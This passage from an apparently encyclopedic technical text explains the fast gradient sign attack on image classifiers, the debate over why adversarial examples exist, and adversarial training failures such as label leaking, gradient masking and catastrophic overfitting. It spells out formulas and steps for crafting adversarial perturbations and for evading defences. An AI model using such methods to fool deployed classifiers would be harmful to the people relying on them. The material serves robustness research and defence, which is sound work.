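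Kurakin and colleagues also tried dividing the gradient by its largest absolute entry instead of its length. The pixel with the largest gradient then moves by $\varepsilon$ and the others move less. For the four-pixel gradient (0.5, −2, 0.1, 1) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the perturbation is (0.025, −0.1, 0.005, 0.05). The predicted increase in loss is 0.26, compared with 0.36 for FGSM, which moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$.

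### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause adversarial examples. Researchers had earlier speculated that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused them. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples might be scattered densely through the space of images, as the rational numbers are among the real numbers.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier, which gives an image the score $w \cdot x$, where $w$ holds one weight per pixel. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Under an L∞ budget the best choice is again the sign step, $\delta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$, which gives

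$$w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The L∞ size of the perturbation stays at $\varepsilon$ however many pixels there are, but the change in the score grows with $n$.

Suppose a classifier for MNIST images has 784 weights of size 0.05, some positive and some negative, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. Each pixel can shift the score by 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. The attacker chooses the sign of each pixel's change so that the shifts add up to 784 × 0.0125 = 9.8. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $0.0125 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.35$. The attacker's perturbation therefore shifts the score $\sqrt{784} = 28$ times as far as typical random noise of the same L∞ size.

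Suppose the classifier has two classes and converts the score $s$ into a probability $1/(1 + e^{-s})$ that the image belongs to the first class. For an image with a score of 4.9, this probability is 0.993. The directed attack lowers the score to −4.9 and the probability to 0.007, which changes the predicted label. Random noise that lowers the score by three standard deviations still leaves the probability at 0.979.

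The advantage over noise is $\|w\|_1 / \|w\|_2$, which is largest, at $\sqrt{n}$, when all the weights have the same size and falls to 1 when a single pixel has all the weight. The attack therefore gains most against classifiers that spread their weight over many pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture). A linear classifier responds to whatever matches its weights, even if something else in the picture is far more prominent.

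They then extended the argument to neural networks, whose designers choose nearly linear parts because such parts make training easier. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Another is the maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several linear functions. If these networks are close enough to linear, a perturbation designed for a linear model should fool them too.

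### An exact attack on logistic regression

For logistic regression, the two-class linear classifier in the example above, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Let $y$ be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let the score be $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $b$ is a constant. The loss and its gradient are

$$L(x, y) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-y s(x)}\right), \qquad \nabla_x L(x, y) = -\frac{y}{1 + e^{y s(x)}} \, w$$

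The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the gradient is $-y \, \text{sign}(w)$. Leaving clipping aside, the FGSM step gives

$$y \, s(x_{\text{adv}}) = y \, s(x) - \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

No perturbation with an L∞ norm of at most $\varepsilon$ can lower $y s(x)$ further, and the loss always rises when $y s(x)$ falls, so this perturbation maximises the loss within that bound. The linear prediction of the new loss is still wrong, because the loss is curved.

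This also means that one can measure the robustness of such a classifier without running an attack. An image keeps its correct label exactly when $y s(x) > \varepsilon \|w\|_1$. Every image in a class gets the same perturbation, and the other class gets its negative.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean test images and 99% of the FGSM images at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. With more than two classes, FGSM is no longer exact even for a linear model. The best perturbation towards one wrong label usually differs from the best one towards another, and the gradient combines them.

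### Results on neural networks

The 2014 experiments covered several kinds of classifier:

| Classifier | Images | $\varepsilon$ | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

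Random guessing among ten classes gives a 90% error rate, so the attack made the linear classifier worse than guessing and the two maxout networks about as bad as guessing. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the large MNIST budget is acceptable because each pixel essentially records ink or no ink. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it does not convert to 25.5 on the scale from 0 to 255.

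The same paper includes the well-known picture of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels a "gibbon" after the attack. The attack used $\varepsilon = 0.007$ on the network's input scale, which corresponds to one brightness level out of 256, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

The radial basis function (RBF) network in the table is much less linear than the others. It gives a class a high probability only for images close to a stored template. FGSM still fooled it more than half the time, but its average confidence fell from 60.6% on clean images to 1.2% on the adversarial images it misclassified, so a user could tell that something was wrong. But templates generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper RBF networks well. They concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb".

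Several other results fit the linear account. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied $\varepsilon$ for an image of a 4, the maxout network's logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The wrong labels covered wide, unbroken ranges of $\varepsilon$, which counts against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny scattered pockets. Training with random noise of $\pm\varepsilon$ on each pixel hardly helped. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, as expected if random shifts mostly cancel.

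"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested two rival ideas. The first was that a network would resist attack if it learned what real digits look like as well as how to tell them apart, but a model of this type, a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, misclassified 97.5% of FGSM images. The second was that individual networks have quirks that would cancel out if several networks were averaged, but an average of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1%.

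FGSM is less effective on ImageNet than on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, which labels about 78% of clean images correctly, and reported an error of 63% to 69% for budgets between 2 and 32 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The least-likely-class version of FGSM left accuracy at 30.8% with a budget of 2, 27.2% with 8 and 29.5% with 16. If the network were linear, the eightfold increase in budget would have shifted its scores eight times as far, and accuracy should have kept falling.

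### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016) challenged the argument most directly, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They agree that the change in the score grows with the number of pixels, but point out that the score grows too, so the ratio between them stays the same. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling the classifiers on 99% of test digits required perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was almost the same, at 0.16 and 0.155, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

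They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise and weigh every pixel on the right about equally. Changing the label requires turning the right half grey, which a person would also see.

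The formula for logistic regression makes the disagreement precise. Leaving clipping aside, FGSM flips a correctly labelled image when

$$\varepsilon > \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_1}$$

In the black-and-white problem this ratio is 0.5 whatever the size of the image, and for 99% of the 3s and 7s it is below 0.25. Linearity explains why many small changes add up to a large one, but how small they can be depends on the data and on what the classifier has learned.

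Enlarging small digits may still be a poor test of whether the number of pixels matters, since interpolation adds pixels without adding detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank large photographs to four sizes between 64×64 and 400×400. They trained separate classifiers at each size and measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool them on 90% of the images. For pictures of vegetable seeds and a classifier based on the image encoder CLIP, this mean squared change fell from $1.74 \times 10^{-6}$ at the smallest size to $1.73 \times 10^{-7}$ at the largest. Its square root, the typical change to a pixel, fell to about a third.

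Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the same general trend for other networks and datasets, so higher resolution seems to make real photographs easier to attack. This only partly supports Goodfellow and colleagues, because the attack took many gradient steps instead of one, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the design of the networks.

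Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether networks are linear near an image. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning its inputs fall into regions within which the logits are exact linear functions of the pixels. They computed every point at which the straight line from an image to its FGSM version passes from one region to another. The line crossed many regions, usually more than a line in a random direction did, and the gradient along it differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

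This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation, in which an image and its FGSM version lie in the same region. Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the argument needs only a roughly constant gradient. Their figure of 250% suggests that the gradient isn't even roughly constant, but FGSM uses only its signs. A gradient that became three times as long without changing direction would differ by 200%, and the attack would work as well as before. Counting how many signs change along the line would be a better test.

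Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that the perturbation crossed up to five times fewer linear regions in networks trained to resist attacks. This is compatible with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The damage in the linear argument is $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, which depends on how steep the function is as well as how straight, so a function that is straight but nearly flat is hard to attack.

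### Rival explanations

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary between two classes can lie close to the data without causing errors on ordinary images. Suppose each image has two features, where the first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always close to 0. If a classifier uses only the first feature, that feature must change by 1 to reach the boundary. A classifier with the score $x_1 + 10 x_2$ labels ordinary images just as well, but a change of about 0.1 in the second feature is enough to reach its boundary. Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. Training doesn't discourage it, because the data hardly vary in the direction of the tilt.

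They found that strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the tilt in linear classifiers. This fits the results of Szegedy and colleagues, whose most heavily regularised linear model was the hardest to fool but also the least accurate.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) offers a reason why a network would rely on directions that people ignore. It argues that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a small perturbation. A network trained only for accuracy will use them, because its training does not favour features such as ears and tails over other predictive patterns.

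Their main experiment went as follows. They took the CIFAR-10 training images, chose a target label for each, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label. They then relabelled the image with the target, so that a slightly altered dog might now carry the label "cat". To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. They trained a fresh network on it and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images:

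| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% |
| Perturbed images, targets fixed by the original class | 43.7% |

Chance would be 10%. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible shapes will call real dogs cats and score badly on the test. The score of 43.7% in the last row means that the perturbations themselves carried information about what real cats look like to a network.

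Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images so that they mainly contained the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robust accuracy. Only the data had changed, so this result is hard to explain if the linear parts of networks are the whole problem.

The features account and the linear argument are compatible. Non-robust features explain why a network gives weight to faint patterns, and the linear argument explains how an attacker can reverse many of these patterns at once. Ilyas and colleagues also accept other causes, such as boundary tilting, and mention adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed without using non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of this kind "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set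 of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features should be called features, since useful features should also help a network learn in ways other than from labelled examples.

Explanations for adversarial examples proposed since 2025 include superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing either superposition or robustness in small artificial models changed the other. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they showed only that training for robustness changes superposition, so the evidence from a realistic network doesn't show which causes which.

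In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 0.9. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimate that this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in about 20 or fewer. A set that large passes close to every image, so a short step should reach it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets.

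Part of that correlation may come from the method. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed 0.9. If a network is easily fooled, a tiny change is enough to pass that threshold, so the samples stay close to random noise, which varies in every dimension. The number of dimensions is then partly another measure of how easily the network is fooled, rather than an independent cause.

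The theory is unsettled even for linear classifiers. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) study attacks that leave the true label unchanged, and find that the effect of extra parameters on vulnerability depends on the measure of size and on the setting. Gorton and Lewis are right that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism. The linear argument still best explains why a directed perturbation does so much more damage than noise, but the evidence from data and training shows that it does not fully explain why networks are vulnerable.

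### Cost and current use

FGSM needs one forward pass and one backward pass per image. The backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass because the attacker doesn't need derivatives for the weights. Checking the perturbed image's label takes another forward pass. FGSM computes one gradient, while the L-BFGS attack may need 1,500.

FGSM requires little computation, which makes it attractive for training, where a network needs new adversarial images at every update. Some methods require even less. According to *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026), one reuses the backward pass that already computes the weight gradients, and another restricts most of the backpropagation to the first layer. Ciosek and colleagues regard the backward pass as the bottleneck even for FGSM, and propose predicting the gradient from the forward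 pass. They have not tried this on image classifiers.

FGSM also serves as a quick test of robustness. Chowdhury (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained a network on each of four image datasets and attacked it with $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.22% | 65.87% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 87.27% | 60.45% |
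| CIFAR-10 | 78.19% | 49.32% |
| ImageNet | 74.26% | 46.70% |

These classifiers were weak even before the attack. The MNIST network misclassified about 14% of clean digits, compared with 7.4% for a plain linear model in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments. Chowdhury rescaled the colour images before training, so a budget of 0.1 may not represent the same size of change for them as for MNIST. Accuracy under FGSM, as under any single attack, is only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

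## Where a single gradient step fails

FGSM measures the slope of the loss at the original image and uses it to predict the effect of a full step of size $\varepsilon$. If the loss curves along the way, the step can pass over images that would have fooled the network and land on one that doesn't. Training on FGSM images can make this worse by producing a network that resists FGSM but hardly any other attack.

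### Stepping over the maximum

Take an image in which only one pixel may change, by up to 0.2, and suppose that brightening it by $\delta$ raises the loss by

$$4\delta - 20\delta^2$$

The slope at the original image is 4, so the linear approximation predicts that a step of 0.2 increases the loss by 0.8. The actual increase is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The loss peaks at $\delta = 0.1$, where the increase is 0.2, and FGSM steps past the peak.

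An iterative attack does better here by taking two steps of 0.05 and recomputing the gradient in between. The slope at $\delta$ is $4 - 40\delta$. After the first step the slope is still 2, so the second step continues to 0.1, where the slope is zero and the loss is at its maximum.

| Budget | Gain FGSM predicts | Gain FGSM gets | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
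| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | −0.25 | 0.2 |

With a budget of 0.25, FGSM lowers the loss, which makes the network more confident in the correct label. The largest possible increase in loss never shrinks as the budget grows, because every smaller perturbation is still allowed. An attack that gets weaker with a larger budget must therefore be failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

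When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget of their one-step least-likely-class attack on ImageNet from 8 to 16 (out of 255), the accuracy of an ordinary Inception v3 rose from 27.2% to 29.5%. The attack therefore succeeded on at least 2.3% of the images with a budget of 8 but failed on them with a budget of 16.

### Missing a chosen label

FGSM does much worse when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner compared it with its iterated form on randomly chosen target labels. For each image they searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ that produced the target label, and they counted a success however large the change was. A failure therefore means that no $\varepsilon$ in the search worked.

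| Dataset | FGSM success | Average L∞ size | Iterated success | Average L∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 42% | 0.26 | 100% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51% | 0.029 | 100% | 0.014 |
| ImageNet | 2% | 0.064 | 99% | 0.01 |

The average perturbation sizes include only successful attacks. FGSM's averages therefore leave out the images that were hardest for it to attack, but they are still larger than the iterated attack's.

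Untargeted FGSM succeeded on all the ImageNet images in the same comparison, with an average change of 0.004, about one brightness level. With 1,000 classes, some wrong label is usually close by, and a rough direction is enough to reach it. To reach one particular label, the attacker has to correct the direction along the way. When the target was the least likely label, FGSM never succeeded, while the iterated attack succeeded 98% of the time.

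### Training on FGSM images

Adversarial training means training a classifier on adversarial examples made against its current weights. FGSM made this affordable, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images:

$$\alpha L(x, y) + (1-\alpha) L\left(x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)), \, y\right)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and computed new perturbations as the weights changed.

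For logistic regression this does what it should. FGSM lowers $y s(x)$ by exactly $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, so the loss on the attacked image is

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon \|w\|_1 - y s(x)}\right)$$

Training a linear classifier on FGSM images can lower its loss only by raising $y s(x)$ relative to $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$, which makes the classifier harder to fool. The term $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$ resembles a penalty on large weights, but it sits inside the loss, so its effect fades once the classifier is confident enough. A deep network can also lower its loss on FGSM images by making FGSM worse at finding perturbations that fool it.

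In early tests on MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached 0.78% on clean images. When the trained network misclassified an FGSM image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

One result from that experiment looks suspicious in hindsight, because knowing a network's weights ought to help an attacker. Images made with the trained network's own gradients caused an error of 17.9% on that network, but images made against the original network caused a slightly higher error of 19.6%.

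Kurakin and colleagues took the method to ImageNet. They replaced half of the images in each batch with one-step adversarial images aimed at the least likely class. They also drew $\varepsilon$ at random between 0 and 16 for each image, because a network trained at a single $\varepsilon$ became robust only to that value. Training cost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images, and the network became almost as accurate on one-step adversarial images as on clean ones. The iterated version of the attack still defeated it:

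| Attack | Training | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 4$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, least likely class | Standard | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step, least likely class | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated, least likely class | Standard | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterated, least likely class | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

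The adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the standard one against the iterated form of ordinary FGSM (23.2% versus 25.9% at $\varepsilon = 16$).

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with FGSM itself, which uses the true label, the attack made images easier for the network to classify. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, but 86.2% on FGSM images with a budget of 2 and 88.7% with a budget of 8.

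This happens because FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation contains information about that label. In logistic regression, every image of a class gets the same perturbation, so the perturbation alone identifies the class. In a deep network, perturbations vary from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that those from a single gradient step are still predictable enough for the network to learn to recognise them.

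They call this label leaking. By their definition, an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attack uses the true label and wrongly when it doesn't. The effect disappeared with attacks that don't use the true label and with iterative attacks, presumably because iterative perturbations are more varied. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network leaks labels too, but only 79 out of 10,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and its many errors on adversarial images had hidden them.

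Replacing the true label with the network's own prediction avoids the problem in testing but works badly for training. A network trained with predicted labels got 40.0% of FGSM images right at $\varepsilon = 16$, compared with 36.7% for a network without adversarial training. Networks trained with the least likely label or a random one got about 72% right.

### Gradient masking

The network trained on least-likely-class images failed against iterated attacks because of gradient masking, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017). Label leaking can't explain the failure, since that training didn't use the true label to make the perturbations. In gradient masking, a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby. One cause is gradients close to zero, as in defensive distillation and the PDF detectors that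 Biggio and colleagues attacked. The ImageNet network's gradients were large enough, but they pointed in directions that didn't help the attacker.

Adversarial training is supposed to find weights that keep the loss low even on the worst image within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta, y)$$

Single-step training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at the one image that FGSM finds. A flexible network can make that loss small by becoming robust, so that no image within the budget has a high loss. It can also change the shape of the loss so that FGSM finds a low-loss image while other images within the budget still have a high loss. Tramèr and colleagues call this second outcome a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system achieves its formal objective but defeats the designer's purpose.

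On the curve $4\delta - 20\delta^2$, for example, FGSM steps to $\delta = 0.2$, where the gain in loss is zero, as it would be for a perfectly robust network whose loss never changed. The gain of 0.2 at $\delta = 0.1$ doesn't enter the training loss.

To test the diagnosis, Tramèr and colleagues took Kurakin and colleagues' network and compared the one-step attack with an iterative one on 1,000 images:

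| Measurement | Standard Inception v3 | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Loss reached by one step, as a share of the loss reached by many | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between one-step and many-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average length of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The gradient got longer with training (last row), which rules out a flat loss, but its direction got worse. Even on the standard network, one step reached only a fifth of the loss that many steps reached, so curvature was already a problem before adversarial training.

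One-step images made with the gradients of an ordinary Inception v4 caused an error of 36.3% on the adversarially trained network, compared with 26.6% for images made with its own gradients. Images made on the adversarially trained network were also less effective against ordinary networks. They caused an error of 36.4% on a standard Inception v3, compared with 43.8% for images made on Inception v4. Adversarial training had made the network's gradients less effective for generating one-step attacks, as well as making the network less sensitive to them.

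### A random step before the gradient

If the loss is sharply curved only close to the image, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' randomised attack first moves every pixel up or down at random by $\alpha$, which gives an image $x'$, and then spends the rest of the budget on an FGSM step:

$$x' = x + \alpha \, \text{sign}(z), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\, \text{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y))$$

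Here $z$ is random noise with one entry per pixel. The attack still computes only one gradient, and in the ImageNet experiments $\alpha$ was half of $\varepsilon$. The table shows the errors with $\varepsilon = 16$, using the least-likely-class form:

| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
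| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random step more than doubled the error and produced a higher error than two gradient steps. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this network's gradients near the image are worse than random directions. The conclusion does not hold for the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, where the second gradient step raised the error more than the random step did.

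To fix this, they added adversarial images made on other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained can't weaken those images by changing its own gradients. This ensemble adversarial training reduced the masking and helped against images made on unfamiliar networks. For Inception v3, the highest error over a range of such attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. It did not help against an attacker with access to the weights. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, report 1.3% accuracy for such a network under the strongest white-box attack they tried.

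Training on the randomised attack also failed to make a network robust. An MNIST network trained this way was more than 90% accurate against the same attack but 18.0% accurate against 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

For some years, researchers took results like these to mean that FGSM was too weak to train with, until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that changing the random start was enough to make it work. They draw each pixel's initial change uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, take a sign step of size $\alpha$, and clip the total change back to the budget. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, this gave 86.2% accuracy under attack, averaged over ten runs, compared with 34.6% for Tramèr and colleagues' version. The older version's accuracy had a standard deviation of 36 points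 across runs.

On CIFAR-10 they trained with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and tested with 50 steps of PGD, restarted from ten random points:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, no random start, stopped early | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 0.00% | 12.1 |
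| PGD with 7 steps | 50.69% | 68.8 |

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, FGSM training with a random start matched the 45.80% that an earlier PGD-trained network had reached. Their own PGD training did 4.6 points better, although they describe the FGSM method as equally effective.

Two of the rows show an accuracy of exactly zero. In these runs the network was becoming more robust, then within a couple of epochs (passes over the training data) it lost all its robustness to PGD, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. It is easy to miss because the network stays robust to the FGSM images it trains on. They detected it by attacking one batch of training images with five steps of PGD after each epoch. Stopping training at that point kept some of the robustness, but left accuracy on clean images at 71% instead of 85%.

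This sudden collapse differs from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images declines slowly over a long training run. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found a method that prevented the collapse but not the slow decline, so the two probably have different causes.

### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by making the training images more varied. Plain FGSM changes each pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ up or down, or not at all, so a network trained on it might become robust to those changes but not to the ones in between. PGD attacks on collapsed networks did tend to find perturbations in between, which is also where the loss peaks in the one-pixel example.

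Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training needs variety in the size of the pixel changes. They ran ten steps of PGD during training, then pushed every pixel's change out to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, whereas it should have collapsed if variety mattered. The network can train on the extreme values alone, as long as an iterative search has chosen the signs.

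Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. The start often points away from the gradient step, and clipping removes whatever goes over the budget. Relative to FGSM's, the root-mean-square length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{a^2}{2} - \frac{a^3}{6}}, \qquad a = \frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}$$

For the recommended step of 10/255, $a$ is 1.25 and the ratio is 0.89, equivalent to a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. A shorter step overshoots less. In the one-pixel example, a step of 0.15 gains 0.15, while the full step of 0.2 gains nothing. For a step of 16/255, $a$ is 2 and the ratio is 1, so the random start no longer shortens the effective step. Wong and colleagues' training collapsed at this setting.

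If the explanation is right, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as FGSM with a random start. It reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step, all with early stopping. The random start raised the largest budget at which training worked only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 the accuracy was again zero.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then measured curvature directly. Their gradient alignment is the cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly chosen image within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In one CIFAR-10 run, the collapse came around epoch 23:

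| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on PGD images | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on FGSM images | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

This is Tramèr and colleagues' degenerate minimum, and it appears within a single epoch.

They located the cause in a very small network, with one convolutional layer and four filters (small patterns of weights that the network slides across the image). During the collapse, one filter grew much larger than the others. It had become a kind of edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, so a small random change to the image switched many of the network's ReLUs on or off and changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they did not find a single filter responsible for the collapse.

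Their remedy, GradAlign, adds 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. With this term, training didn't collapse even at a budget of 32/255. But it took about three times as long as training with plain FGSM, because the program has to differentiate a quantity that is itself computed from gradients.

The results on ImageNet were less consistent. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, but the version with a random start collapsed at 6/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat these compute-heavy runs, so the reversal at 6/255 may be due to chance.

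### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

Gradient alignment describes what has happened to the network, but it doesn't explain why training reaches that state or doesn't recover from it. To look for the cause in the weights, Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a CIFAR-10 network with plain FGSM and saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, accuracy under PGD stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

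Pan then moved the network's weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their current ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this path. After the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness along the same path. Pan concludes that the training loss barely favours the robust weights, so random fluctuations can move the network away from them and training does not return it to them.

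The evidence that no barrier separates the two kinds of network is convincing, but "flat" may be too strong. Pan trained with label smoothing, which in his setting makes the target probability 0.64 for the correct class and 0.04 for each of the others. A loss measured against those targets can't fall below about 1.44, and a network that guesses uniformly gets 2.30. A 7.5% change in loss is then at least an eighth of the range between them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw accuracy on FGSM images double at the collapse. That should lower a training loss computed on FGSM images, so training may favour the collapsed network.

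Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. This works only if the averaged weights stay robust, so it can't fix plain FGSM training, where they eventually lose robustness too. The method he combined it with collapsed in half of its runs without the reset and in none of four runs with it, but the reset was triggered in only one of those four. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. One run ended with 50.6% robust accuracy when the threshold was 8 points and 7.9% when it was 10.

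Two other recent accounts concern what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as similar to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern instead of the picture. This fits well with label leaking, where the FGSM perturbation acts as the trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. This loss could equally be a cause or a consequence of the collapse.

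### Remedies compared

Many remedies change the starting point or the step. According to *SORA* (2026), one method ignores pixels whose gradients are negligible. Plain FGSM moves those pixels by the full $\varepsilon$, although the signs of their gradients are hardly reliable. N-FGSM adds stronger noise than Wong and colleagues did and doesn't clip the result. This tends to make the perturbation longer than FGSM's, yet training rarely collapses, so noise can't help only by shortening the perturbation.

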